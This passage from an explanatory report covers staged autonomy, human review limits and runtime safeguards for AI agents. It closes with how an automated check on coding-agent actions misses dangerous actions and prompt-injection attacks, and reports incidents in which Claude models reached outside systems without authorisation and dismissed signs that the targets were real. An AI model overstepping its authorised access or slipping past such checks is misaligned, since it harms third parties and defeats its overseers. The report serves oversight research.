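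The two-person rule is more promising, but limited. If two people each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would stop about 25%. The real figure would probably be lower because people tend to overlook the same things.

### Measures that improve supervision

The simplest measure is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions, 10 of them dangerous and evenly spread, and a reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. A reviewer who sees all 500 stops 0.6 dangerous actions on average. If a filter passes on only 40 actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the same reviewer stops 1.4, more than twice as many, while reviewing less than a tenth of the actions.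 Most of the dangerous actions still get through. A filter that blocked all 40 would stop 8 dangerous actions but also block 32 harmless ones.

Developers can reduce the number of prompts without giving up control. They can run the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which it can do little damage, and have it ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, although the benefit depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. Developers can also limit what a lasting permission covers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one project folder. Its 16 users chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts, where it had no such limit.

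Showing people what an action will change may also help, but the evidence is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new files) less often approved four kinds of risky action without close review. Diffs may give people something definite to check, or careful people may be more likely to read them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried redesigning the display, first comparing three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between displays. People who saw the steps often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

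Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a full interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, but the team detected no meaningful improvement in accuracy. Participants who missed an error were also more confident than before, so a clearer display can make a wrong answer more convincing. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that better tools will not be enough without changes to how people work.

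Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the actual results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but their checks were more relevant, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw the evidence. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since every participant received the feedback.

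In ordinary work, reviewers get no feedback on errors that nobody finds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's tester study shows how to do this safely, by changing only the text that the reviewer sees. Measuring one person's performance takes a fair number of planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that, with this kind of monitoring, reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors or resent them as surveillance.

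The evidence for breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI is mostly indirect. The fall from 17% to 5% is a reason to keep sessions short, but it doesn't show that a break restores attention. Practice is worth keeping because skill matters. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people.

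Supervision takes effort, and people may have adopted the agent to save effort. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey as very or extremely demanding. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, even though an automatic log needs no attention from the supervisor while the agent works and lets someone later trace a failure that everyone missed.

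## How should an agent's autonomy be extended in stages?

Because supervisors miss many failures, the harm an agent can do before anyone notices depends largely on how much authority it has. Developers usually extend that authority in steps, starting where mistakes would do the least harm. In *shadow mode*, developers run the agent on live inputs and record its decisions without carrying them out. An agent's *operating domain* is the set of conditions, such as places or task types, in which it may act.

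| Stage | What it measures | What it cannot measure | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Performance over many cheap attempts, including dangerous ones | Failures caused by whatever the simulator leaves out | Paired trials in which few simulated passes fail in reality |
| Shadow mode | What the agent would do with live inputs | How the world reacts to the agent's actions | Few harmful choices among its disagreements with people |
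| Supervised action | Results of real actions that a person can stop | How often the agent would fail alone | A tolerable failure rate even after counting the necessary interventions |
| Unsupervised action in a narrow operating domain | The real failure rate in that domain | Performance anywhere else | An upper bound on failures below an agreed limit, and a tested way back |
| Expansion | Performance in each added condition | Conditions not yet added | The same evidence again for each addition |

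*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar sequence for learned policies and allows full deployment only after developers have tested monitoring and rollback. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists evidence for promoting an agent, including how often people agree with it, how often they override it, and whether its performance holds up across shifts and teams. It sets no thresholds because they depend on the job, so someone still has to choose them, preferably before seeing the results.

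*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that maintain computer systems, argues that an agent should gain autonomy based on how it has used the authority it already has. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor reason to skip a stage. The survey recommends that the first actions an agent is allowed to take be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. At a help desk, correcting a delivery address before dispatch meets these criteria much better than closing an account.

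### What shadow mode leaves out

In shadow mode, a clerk answers customers while the help-desk agent reads the same messages and drafts replies that nobody sends. This exposes the agent to their real spelling, missing records and slow databases without a bad draft harming anyone.

But the customer's next message responds to the clerk, so if the agent would have replied differently, the conversation after that point is weak evidence of where its own reply would have led. A robot arm in shadow mode likewise always follows the operator's path, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Plain copying of demonstrations has the same weakness.

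When the agent and the clerk disagree, the clerk is sometimes wrong, so reviewers have to judge the disagreements, ideally without knowing which answer came from the agent. They should also check a sample of the agreements, since the clerk and the agent may have made the same mistake.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call this a *silent trial* and have published more about their experience with it than most other users of AI. Many of the tools they test this way are prediction models that take no actions, but the method is the same.

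Trials differ in what they count as the right answer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted how long each child would stay. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, the system stored its predictions where clinicians could not see them, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual stays. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, staff reviewed a chest X-ray tool's hidden outputs afterwards and used the findings to configure the tool and prepare its safety documents.

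*The silent trial*, from 2022, provides the clearest case for the method. It describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. On past records the model's AUC was 0.90, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen infant with a blockage above one without it 90% of the time. In the silent trial the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

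Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, took an agent through three stages. The agent searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent misses events or reports false ones. On 263 past notes, the agent scored 0.92 for detecting current events. It then ran silently for three months in 2025 on 884 new notes, where it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

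The two tests differ because the silent score combines detection with judgements of whether the doctor blamed the treatment and how certain the doctor was. But on the past notes, the agent scored 0.92 and 0.93 on those two judgements for current events, so including them is unlikely to explain much of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients. The agent's severity grades matched human review in only 62% of the notes.

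In the third stage, 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the agent's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and staff agreed with one another much more often. They were also somewhat more likely to get every label right, but their severity grades did not clearly become more accurate. Part of the greater agreement may therefore come from staff accepting the same suggestion. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly notes that, with live tools, close agreement between staff and a model can be a sign of overreliance.

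### What changes when the tool goes live

A silent trial can show how many alerts a tool would send but not whether anyone would respond to them. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a randomised trial of sepsis alerts in a Thai hospital. The model's AUC was 0.93, but nobody could have worked out from that how much live alerts would speed up treatment. With live alerts, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, while the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

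Results for alerts that predict cardiac arrest are less certain. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (January 2026) found fewer arrests and deaths when staff had the alerts, and worse outcomes where they responded late or ignored them. The trial was not randomised, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (May 2026) studied a staggered introduction of alerts in Korean hospitals. Patients received critical care and stronger antibiotics sooner after an alert, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts.

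Going live also makes the tool's accuracy harder to measure. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents a cardiac arrest, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records because no arrest followed it. Developers therefore have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool, preferably by assigning it at random.

### Why supervised results flatter the agent

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 tasks under supervision. A person intervenes in 40 of them, all of which then succeed, and 6 of the others fail, so the supervised failure rate is 0.3%. Without supervision, the agent's failure rate would have been between 0.3%, if none of the interventions prevented a failure, and 2.3% (46 failures), if all of them did. The record does not show where in this range the true rate lies, and sampling error widens the range further. For 46 failures in 2,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval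 extends to about 3.1%.

A better supervisor makes the problem worse. If the supervisor had also prevented four of the six failures, the supervised rate would have fallen to 0.1% with no change in the agent, while the upper figure would still be 2.3%. Developers should therefore report interventions alongside failures. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a first clinical study of a conversational medical AI in which researchers counted how often a safety supervisor interrupted. A low number of interruptions is reassuring only if someone also checks for failures the supervisor missed.

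A pilot in Utah provides a real example of such a range. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended during the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. If the AI had acted alone, between 3% and 9% of its renewals would have been questionable, depending on whether the second physician's approval counts. The physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, but the state has begun an independent review.

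An agent that hands difficult cases to people can look excellent when judged only by its success rate on the easier cases it keeps. Developers should report the share of cases it hands over alongside that success rate, particularly if they later want it to hand over fewer.

### Replaying interventions

Developers can narrow the range by using a simulator to recreate the situation just before each intervention and letting the agent continue alone. If 25 of the 40 replays end in failure, the estimated unsupervised failure rate is (6 + 25)/2,000, or 1.55%.

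This estimate depends on the simulator, so the fidelity gap affects it too. In the invented paired trials of drawer opening, 25 of the 85 simulated passes failed in reality, and 5 of the 15 simulated failures succeeded. If the replays had the same error rates, about 4 of the 15 that passed would have failed in reality, and about 8 of the 25 that failed would have succeeded. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to about 1.35%.

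Even that correction may be wrong, because people tend to intervene when something unusual happens, and a simulator is least reliable in unusual situations. At a help desk, for example, the simulator would have to continue the conversation as a customer who was already annoyed. If the simulated customer were more patient than the real one, too many interventions would look unnecessary in the replay.

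A few real tests can help check the replays. Where a mistake would be minor and reversible, the supervisor can mark the moment they would have stepped in and let the agent carry on. If the developer chooses these cases at random from the harmless ones, the results show how often the replays are right. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous cases, which nobody should test this way.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

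During a pilot, a developer will want to check the results every day and promote the agent as soon as they are good enough. With an ordinary statistical test, these repeated checks make a false positive more likely. The chance is 5% if the developer checks once, after a number of trials fixed in advance, but it rises to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks, because random variation can produce a passing result at any of them.

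An *anytime-valid* test keeps the chance at 5% however often the developer looks and whenever they stop. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, published such a test in June that also uses simulators. It treats every possible success rate as a claim to bet against. To test the claim that a robot arm succeeds 50% of the time, the developer would:

1. Start with an imaginary wealth of 1.
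2. Choose a stake, s, before each real trial, using the simulators' predictions.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + s × (result − 0.5) after the trial, where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Reject the claim if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the claim is true, gains and losses cancel on average, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer runs the same test on every other possible success rate, and the rates that the test doesn't reject form a 95% confidence interval.

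The simulators only affect the stakes. If c is the claimed rate, m the success rate that the simulators predict, and v the variance of the simulated results, the stake is

s = (m − c) / (v + (m − c)²)

subject to a limit that keeps the wealth above zero. For a simulator that predicts 70% success, m is 0.7, v is 0.21 and s is 0.8. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. If the arm really does succeed 70% of the time, the wealth takes just under 40 trials on average to reach 20.

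If a simulator predicts 90% success, the stake is 1.6, and the multipliers are 1.8 for a success and 0.2 for a failure. For an arm that really succeeds 70% of the time, the wealth then tends to shrink because the failures reduce it more than the successes increase it, and the developer may never reject the 50% claim. For an arm that really succeeds 50% of the time, the average multiplier is still (1.8 + 0.2)/2 = 1, so the simulator's optimism does not raise the risk of a false rejection. A bad simulator can therefore waste real trials without making the interval invalid. The method limits this waste by using many simulators at once and shifting weight towards those that have best predicted the real results so far. Unlike SureSim, it needs no paired trials.

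*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, August 2026) reported intervals about 52% narrower on average than those from other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials. The tests included a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. For the last two, the "simulators" were invented probability distributions rather than models of the robots, so those tests provide little evidence of how much a realistic simulator would help. The betting method also does not reduce the roughly 30,000 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

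The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent and its mix of cases stay the same. After an update, the developer has to start again with a wealth of 1. The developer can still use the old version's record to set the stakes, because any stake chosen before the trial is valid.

### Limited release and rollback

When supervision ends, releasing the agent to a small share of users first limits the damage from its failures. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes sending 1–5% of traffic to a new version while staff watch its error rate and how often it passes customers to human staff. If a service has 100,000 conversations a day and the new version fails in 1% of them, a 1% release causes about 10 failures a day, compared with 1,000 for a full release. Assigning customers at random also allows a fair same-day comparison with the old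 version. For hospitals, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes turning on alerts bed by bed or unit by unit, with rules for stopping.

A betting test can also serve as a rollback alarm. Suppose the developer tolerates a 1% failure rate and wants to detect a rise to 3%. The test's wealth triples after each failure and falls by about 2% after each success, and the developer withdraws the agent if the wealth reaches 20. If the failure rate stays at or below 1%, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm takes about 260 conversations on average.

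A good record makes this alarm slow to respond. After 1,000 successes in a row, the wealth is almost zero, and if the agent then began to fail 3% of the time, the alarm would take about 1,800 conversations to trigger. The developer can reset the wealth to 1 every month, but each reset can raise the overall chance of a false alarm by up to 5 percentage points.

Some conditions should reduce an agent's autonomy before it fails. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a clinical model when the inputs it requires are unavailable. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* proposes returning an agent to shadow mode when the monitoring data changes, because the developer can no longer tell how well the agent is working. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent earns a level separately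 for each type of task and loses it automatically if new results cross a set limit.

These are mostly proposals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, change and retire their models. Rolling back to an old version does not recover refunds that the new one has already paid. Returning an agent to shadow mode also means that people must do its work, and an employer that has laid off its clerks or let their skills fade may have nobody who can take over.

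### Retesting after an update

An update can invalidate the results of earlier stages, even if the developer changes only the instructions. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering revalidation after changes to the model, prompts, knowledge sources, permissions or interface. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes running the full set of evaluations before any model change.

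Repeating every stage for each update could take longer than the time between updates. A faster approach is to run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and review the cases where they differ. If they choose the same action in 98% of 10,000 cases, reviewers have 200 to examine. Reviewers would still miss errors that both versions make and the later effects of any new choice, so a version that passes should begin with a small release. A change that gives the agent new powers needs more scrutiny, because the old version's record has no comparable cases.

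### The cost of going slowly

If an agent is better than what people have now, extending its autonomy in stages delays the benefit. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that obstacles to getting a prescription account for about 30% of the problem. Taken at face value, that is over 37,000 deaths a year. But Doctronic could prevent far fewer, because the obstacles include being unable to afford the medicine, which faster renewals would not fix.

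The pilot has moved slowly and was still in its first phase seven months after it started. The pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients with review before each renewal, a second of 1,000 patients with review afterwards, and a third in which physicians check 5–10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that 10% sampling will begin in the second phase.

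The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) thought the state had moved too fast. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision and objected that the state had not consulted it beforehand. State officials refused the board's request to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

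That review also answers much of the objection about delay, because patients in the first phase can already request a renewal at any hour and wait only for a physician's approval. Staging postpones only the remaining savings in time and labour. Patients lose more in shadow mode, when they get nothing from the tool, but the tool may not have helped them anyway. If the hospital had skipped the silent trial of the kidney model, doctors would have received advice no better than chance.

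Delay is harder to justify when a stage isn't producing useful evidence. A tool whose mistakes are minor and reversible can advance sooner, and an anytime-valid test lets a good tool advance as soon as its results are strong enough. Regulators also need to know what harm delay causes. About three months into the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because the pilot had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Recording missed doses and waiting times from the first phase onward would have helped the state weigh the harm of delay against the risk of moving on.

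## Which safeguards work in situations the simulator did not contain?

Even after a careful staged release, an agent will eventually encounter something that neither its simulator nor its trials contained, such as black ice or a customer acting for a relative who has died. Runtime safeguards are meant for these situations. A detector can warn that the agent is about to fail, a simpler controller can take over, or a hard limit can keep the damage small. These safeguards don't need a model of the whole task, but most rely on a few facts about it, such as how slippery the road is, and those facts can also be wrong.

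### Detecting a failure early

A failure detector continually scores the risk that an agent will fail and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate, from the internal activity of a robot's policy, whether the current attempt will fail. The threshold must be low enough to catch failures but high enough to avoid stopping the robot unnecessarily.

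*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from successful runs. Suppose a robot arm completes 19 successful runs, and the developer notes the highest risk score in each. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 runs, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. Placing the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to 5% or less. With n successful runs and a chosen false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score whose rank from the bottom is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 99 runs and a rate of 5%, that is the 95th-lowest score.

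This guarantee covers only false alarms, so it holds even for a bad detector. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the developer might have collected, so the false alarm rate for any one threshold may be somewhat higher or lower.

Risk scores naturally rise and fall as a robot reaches, grasps and lifts, so *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold that changes during the run. It also measures how far into a failed run the alarm comes, because an alarm can't prevent a failure that has already happened.

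*Sentinel*, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs no examples of failure. One part checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, because erratic replanning is a warning sign. That check would miss a robot that is consistently doing the wrong thing, so a vision-language model also assesses video to determine whether the task is progressing.

### Why a simulated threshold fails in reality

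The conformal guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same conditions as the runs that set the threshold. A simulator with a fidelity gap breaks this assumption. Suppose the scores of successful simulated runs follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of these runs trigger false alarms. If noise from real cameras raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 26%. If real conditions lower the scores, false alarms become rarer but the detector misses more failures.

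To prepare their detector for such changes, Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train it and set its threshold. On a real arm, the average F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the policy π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a variant called π0-FAST. A rule that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because more than half of the runs failed. That rule would be useless in practice because it would stop every run, and the averages include thresholds that no developer would choose. Even so, the π0 detector is clearly far from reliable.

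In the same experiments, a detector trained only in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, did better than one that used a small set of real runs for both training and setting the threshold. This makes sense because only the runs used to set the threshold have to match deployment. A developer can therefore train the detector in the simulator and save the real runs for the threshold.

The number of real runs still limits the false-alarm rate a developer can guarantee. For π0, the team had 14 successful runs under ordinary conditions for setting the threshold, so the lowest rate it could guarantee was 1 in 15, or about 7%. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that a kind of change they did not include could still make the detector unreliable.

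### A trusted controller in reserve

An alarm helps only if a safe action follows, and a person may need seconds to react. *Run-time assurance* makes the response automatic. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A complex policy controls the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. If continuing would be unsafe according to a switching rule, control passes to a *fallback*, a controller simple enough for engineers to analyse.

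*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback does not have to be able to do the job. A car's fallback may only be able to stop the car. A help desk's fallback may only send a fixed message and transfer the customer to a clerk.

The difficult part is timing the switch, which has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Engineers work out the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and the monitor switches before the system leaves that set. The safety argument doesn't depend on what the policy does before then, so it holds even if the policy is a neural network trained in a very poor simulator.

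If engineers can prove safety only for a small set of states, the monitor will often interrupt the policy unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) reduces these interruptions by keeping several fallbacks and recalculating their safe regions as conditions change. On a path-following robot, the design kept the robot safe when researchers injected faults and when a policy trained to copy demonstrations made errors.

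### A braking example

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks every action and changes only the unsafe ones, so the policy keeps control most of the time. Engineers often build one from a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit of safety. The shield restricts how fast h may fall.

Take a car travelling at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, its tyres can slow it by about 8 m/s², so it needs v²/16 metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 25 metres. The barrier function is the distance left over:

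h = d − v²/16

Suppose the shield lets h fall by no more than its own value each second. Driving forward reduces h, and slowing down increases it, which gives a limit on acceleration:

acceleration ≤ 8 × (h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the limit works out as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | h | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 | Accelerating at up to 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | Holding a steady speed |
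| 35 m | 10 | Braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 | Full braking only |

If the brakes work as the formula assumes, h never drops below zero and the car stops in time. The shield doesn't change the actions of a policy that already brakes early enough.

If the road is slippery and the true friction is 0.4, the tyres can slow the car by only 4 m/s², and it needs 50 metres to stop. The shield still permits a steady 72 km/h at 45 metres, when even full braking can no longer prevent a collision. As the car gets closer, the shield requires more braking than the tyres can supply. A policy that drives as fast as the shield allows would hit the obstacle at about 35 km/h. The shield's calculation is correct, but its guarantee assumes a road with twice the grip.

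### Friction errors in tests

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) measured how large an error in assumed friction a shield can tolerate. Their shield uses a neural network to estimate the states from which a car can stay on a track at a given friction. They varied the true and assumed friction separately in simulation, with 30 runs for each of 81 combinations. The car stayed on the track in every run when the assumed friction was correct, and errors of about 0.1 did no harm. But when the true friction was 0.72 and the shield assumed 0.92, the car left the track in 73% of runs.

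Assuming too little friction was also unsafe. When the true friction was 0.92, assuming a value 0.2 too low led to failure in 40% of runs, about the same as assuming one 0.2 too high. The cautious commands themselves could take the car off the track. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) gives a simpler example of how a low estimate can be dangerous. A car that underestimates the friction available to the vehicle ahead overestimates that vehicle's stopping distance, and so follows it too closely.

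Sahin and colleagues also tested the shield on a full-size car, with a professional driver trying to leave the course. The car's centre stayed within the boundaries in every session. However, the road was dry and the assumed friction was never wrong by more than 0.12, so the test did not include errors as large as those that caused failures in simulation.

A shield can adapt if it estimates friction while driving. In tests reported in *VLM-CASE* (2026), controllers that kept assuming normal grip on snow slid out of their lane, and only half of their runs succeeded, while friction adaptation kept the car in its lane. But the estimate can come too late. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a car that detects a slippery stretch only on reaching it. If there is an obstacle on that stretch or just beyond it, braking may no longer be a valid fallback.

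A vehicle's brakes, like the road, can differ from the model. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that kept a truck at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead in simulation. On the real truck it consistently failed, because the brakes responded later than the model assumed. At times the actual acceleration differed from the commanded acceleration by about 4 m/s². The team measured this error and added a margin for it. With one of the better settings, the truck kept a safe distance in all three runs, but at 16 m/s it followed 4.7 metres further back than the intended 25 metres. A much more cautious setting doubled the following distance.

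So the safeguard also had a fidelity gap, which the team closed using measurements from the real truck. Correcting a shield is easier than correcting a whole simulator because a shield depends on far fewer quantities.

Allowing for uncertainty does not always cost performance. Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, studied a one-wheeled vehicle that turns only if a push overcomes the tyre's friction. A supervising program brakes if the predicted braking path would leave the safe area. They tested it on 500 simulated vehicles:

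| Supervisor | Missions completed | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for uncertainty in friction and braking | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Uses average values | 84.0% | 7.2% |
| Ignores friction | 1.8% | 20.4% |

The simulated vehicles came from the same models that the supervisor used, so this comparison does not show what would happen on a surface outside the expected range.

### Shields on robot arms

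A robot arm's shield needs the positions of the arm and the hazard. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) fitted simple three-dimensional shapes around an arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, and another around an object to avoid. The shield altered the policy's commands to keep the arm away from the object. In simulation, the shield reduced collisions from 66% of attempts to 27% and raised collision-free successes from 29% to 50%. In tests on a real robot, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the shield and 11 of 16 without it.

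That is a large improvement, but far from a guarantee. In theory, the shield prevents every collision with the shapes it guards if the object stays still and the robot knows the object's exact position and shape. In these tests, the object often moved, a camera estimated its position, and the shield did not cover the upper arm. When the shield could find no safe command, it carried out the policy's original command, whereas a Simplex design would have switched to a fallback.

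Shields can also prevent a robot from finishing its work. When Agarwal's hazard moved back and forth, the shield lowered task completion from 68.6% to 62.8%. *VLPSA* (2026), which protects a robot's whole body, reports fewer collisions in every case. Its shield made some tasks succeed more often by preventing collisions that would have ended them, but it hindered others. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), robots with a fixed plan tended to jitter in front of an obstacle because the plan kept pushing them forward and the shield kept pushing them back. When two obstacles were close together, the robot sometimes avoided one and hit the other. A policy trained with the shield on might learn to go around obstacles.

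### Limiting what a software agent can do

Designers can rarely write a formula like h for a software agent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes checks on agents that change cloud systems, notes that ordinary shields enforce formal conditions, whereas these agents make mistakes of meaning. For example, deleting a database is a serious mistake unless its owner asked for it. A check on such an action can therefore only estimate whether it is safe.

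Limiting the consequences of an agent's actions avoids much of this problem. The shop could give its help-desk agent an account that can read orders and issue refunds but cannot delete records or change prices. It could hold each refund for a day so a clerk can cancel it. It could also cap refunds at $50 each and $1,000 a day. The agent then cannot pay out more than $1,000 a day in mistaken refunds, however badly the user simulator misrepresented customers. The daily cap is essential because the agent could get around the $50 limit by paying $200 in four parts.

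The payment system has to enforce these limits, since an agent may ignore or misread an instruction in its prompt. Customers with large claims have to wait for a person. The limits still allow some harm, such as twenty wrong refunds of $50 or false statements to customers.

### An automated check on each action

Claude Code's auto mode combines limits of this kind with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project folder because version control lets the user undo the edits. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, must pass the check first.

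The check has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

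The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. This means that neither a persuasive excuse nor an instruction hidden in a web page can influence it, but it also cannot be used to determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it must return control to the user. This suits a check whose blocks are mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the check would stop about 8 of them and also block about 40 harmless ones. Ending the session at every block would make the agent unusable, while a retry causes little disruption. Three blocks in a row are much stronger evidence than a single block that something is wrong.

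More recent tests are encouraging. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the check more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original check had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

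In a separate test, attackers tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models through planted text, and never succeeded with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for the check itself, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without it.

### Agents that take reality for a simulation

An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation and conclude that its actions do no harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

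Anthropic found that the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The mistaken belief in a simulation was only part of the problem, because one model recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that the exercise included it.

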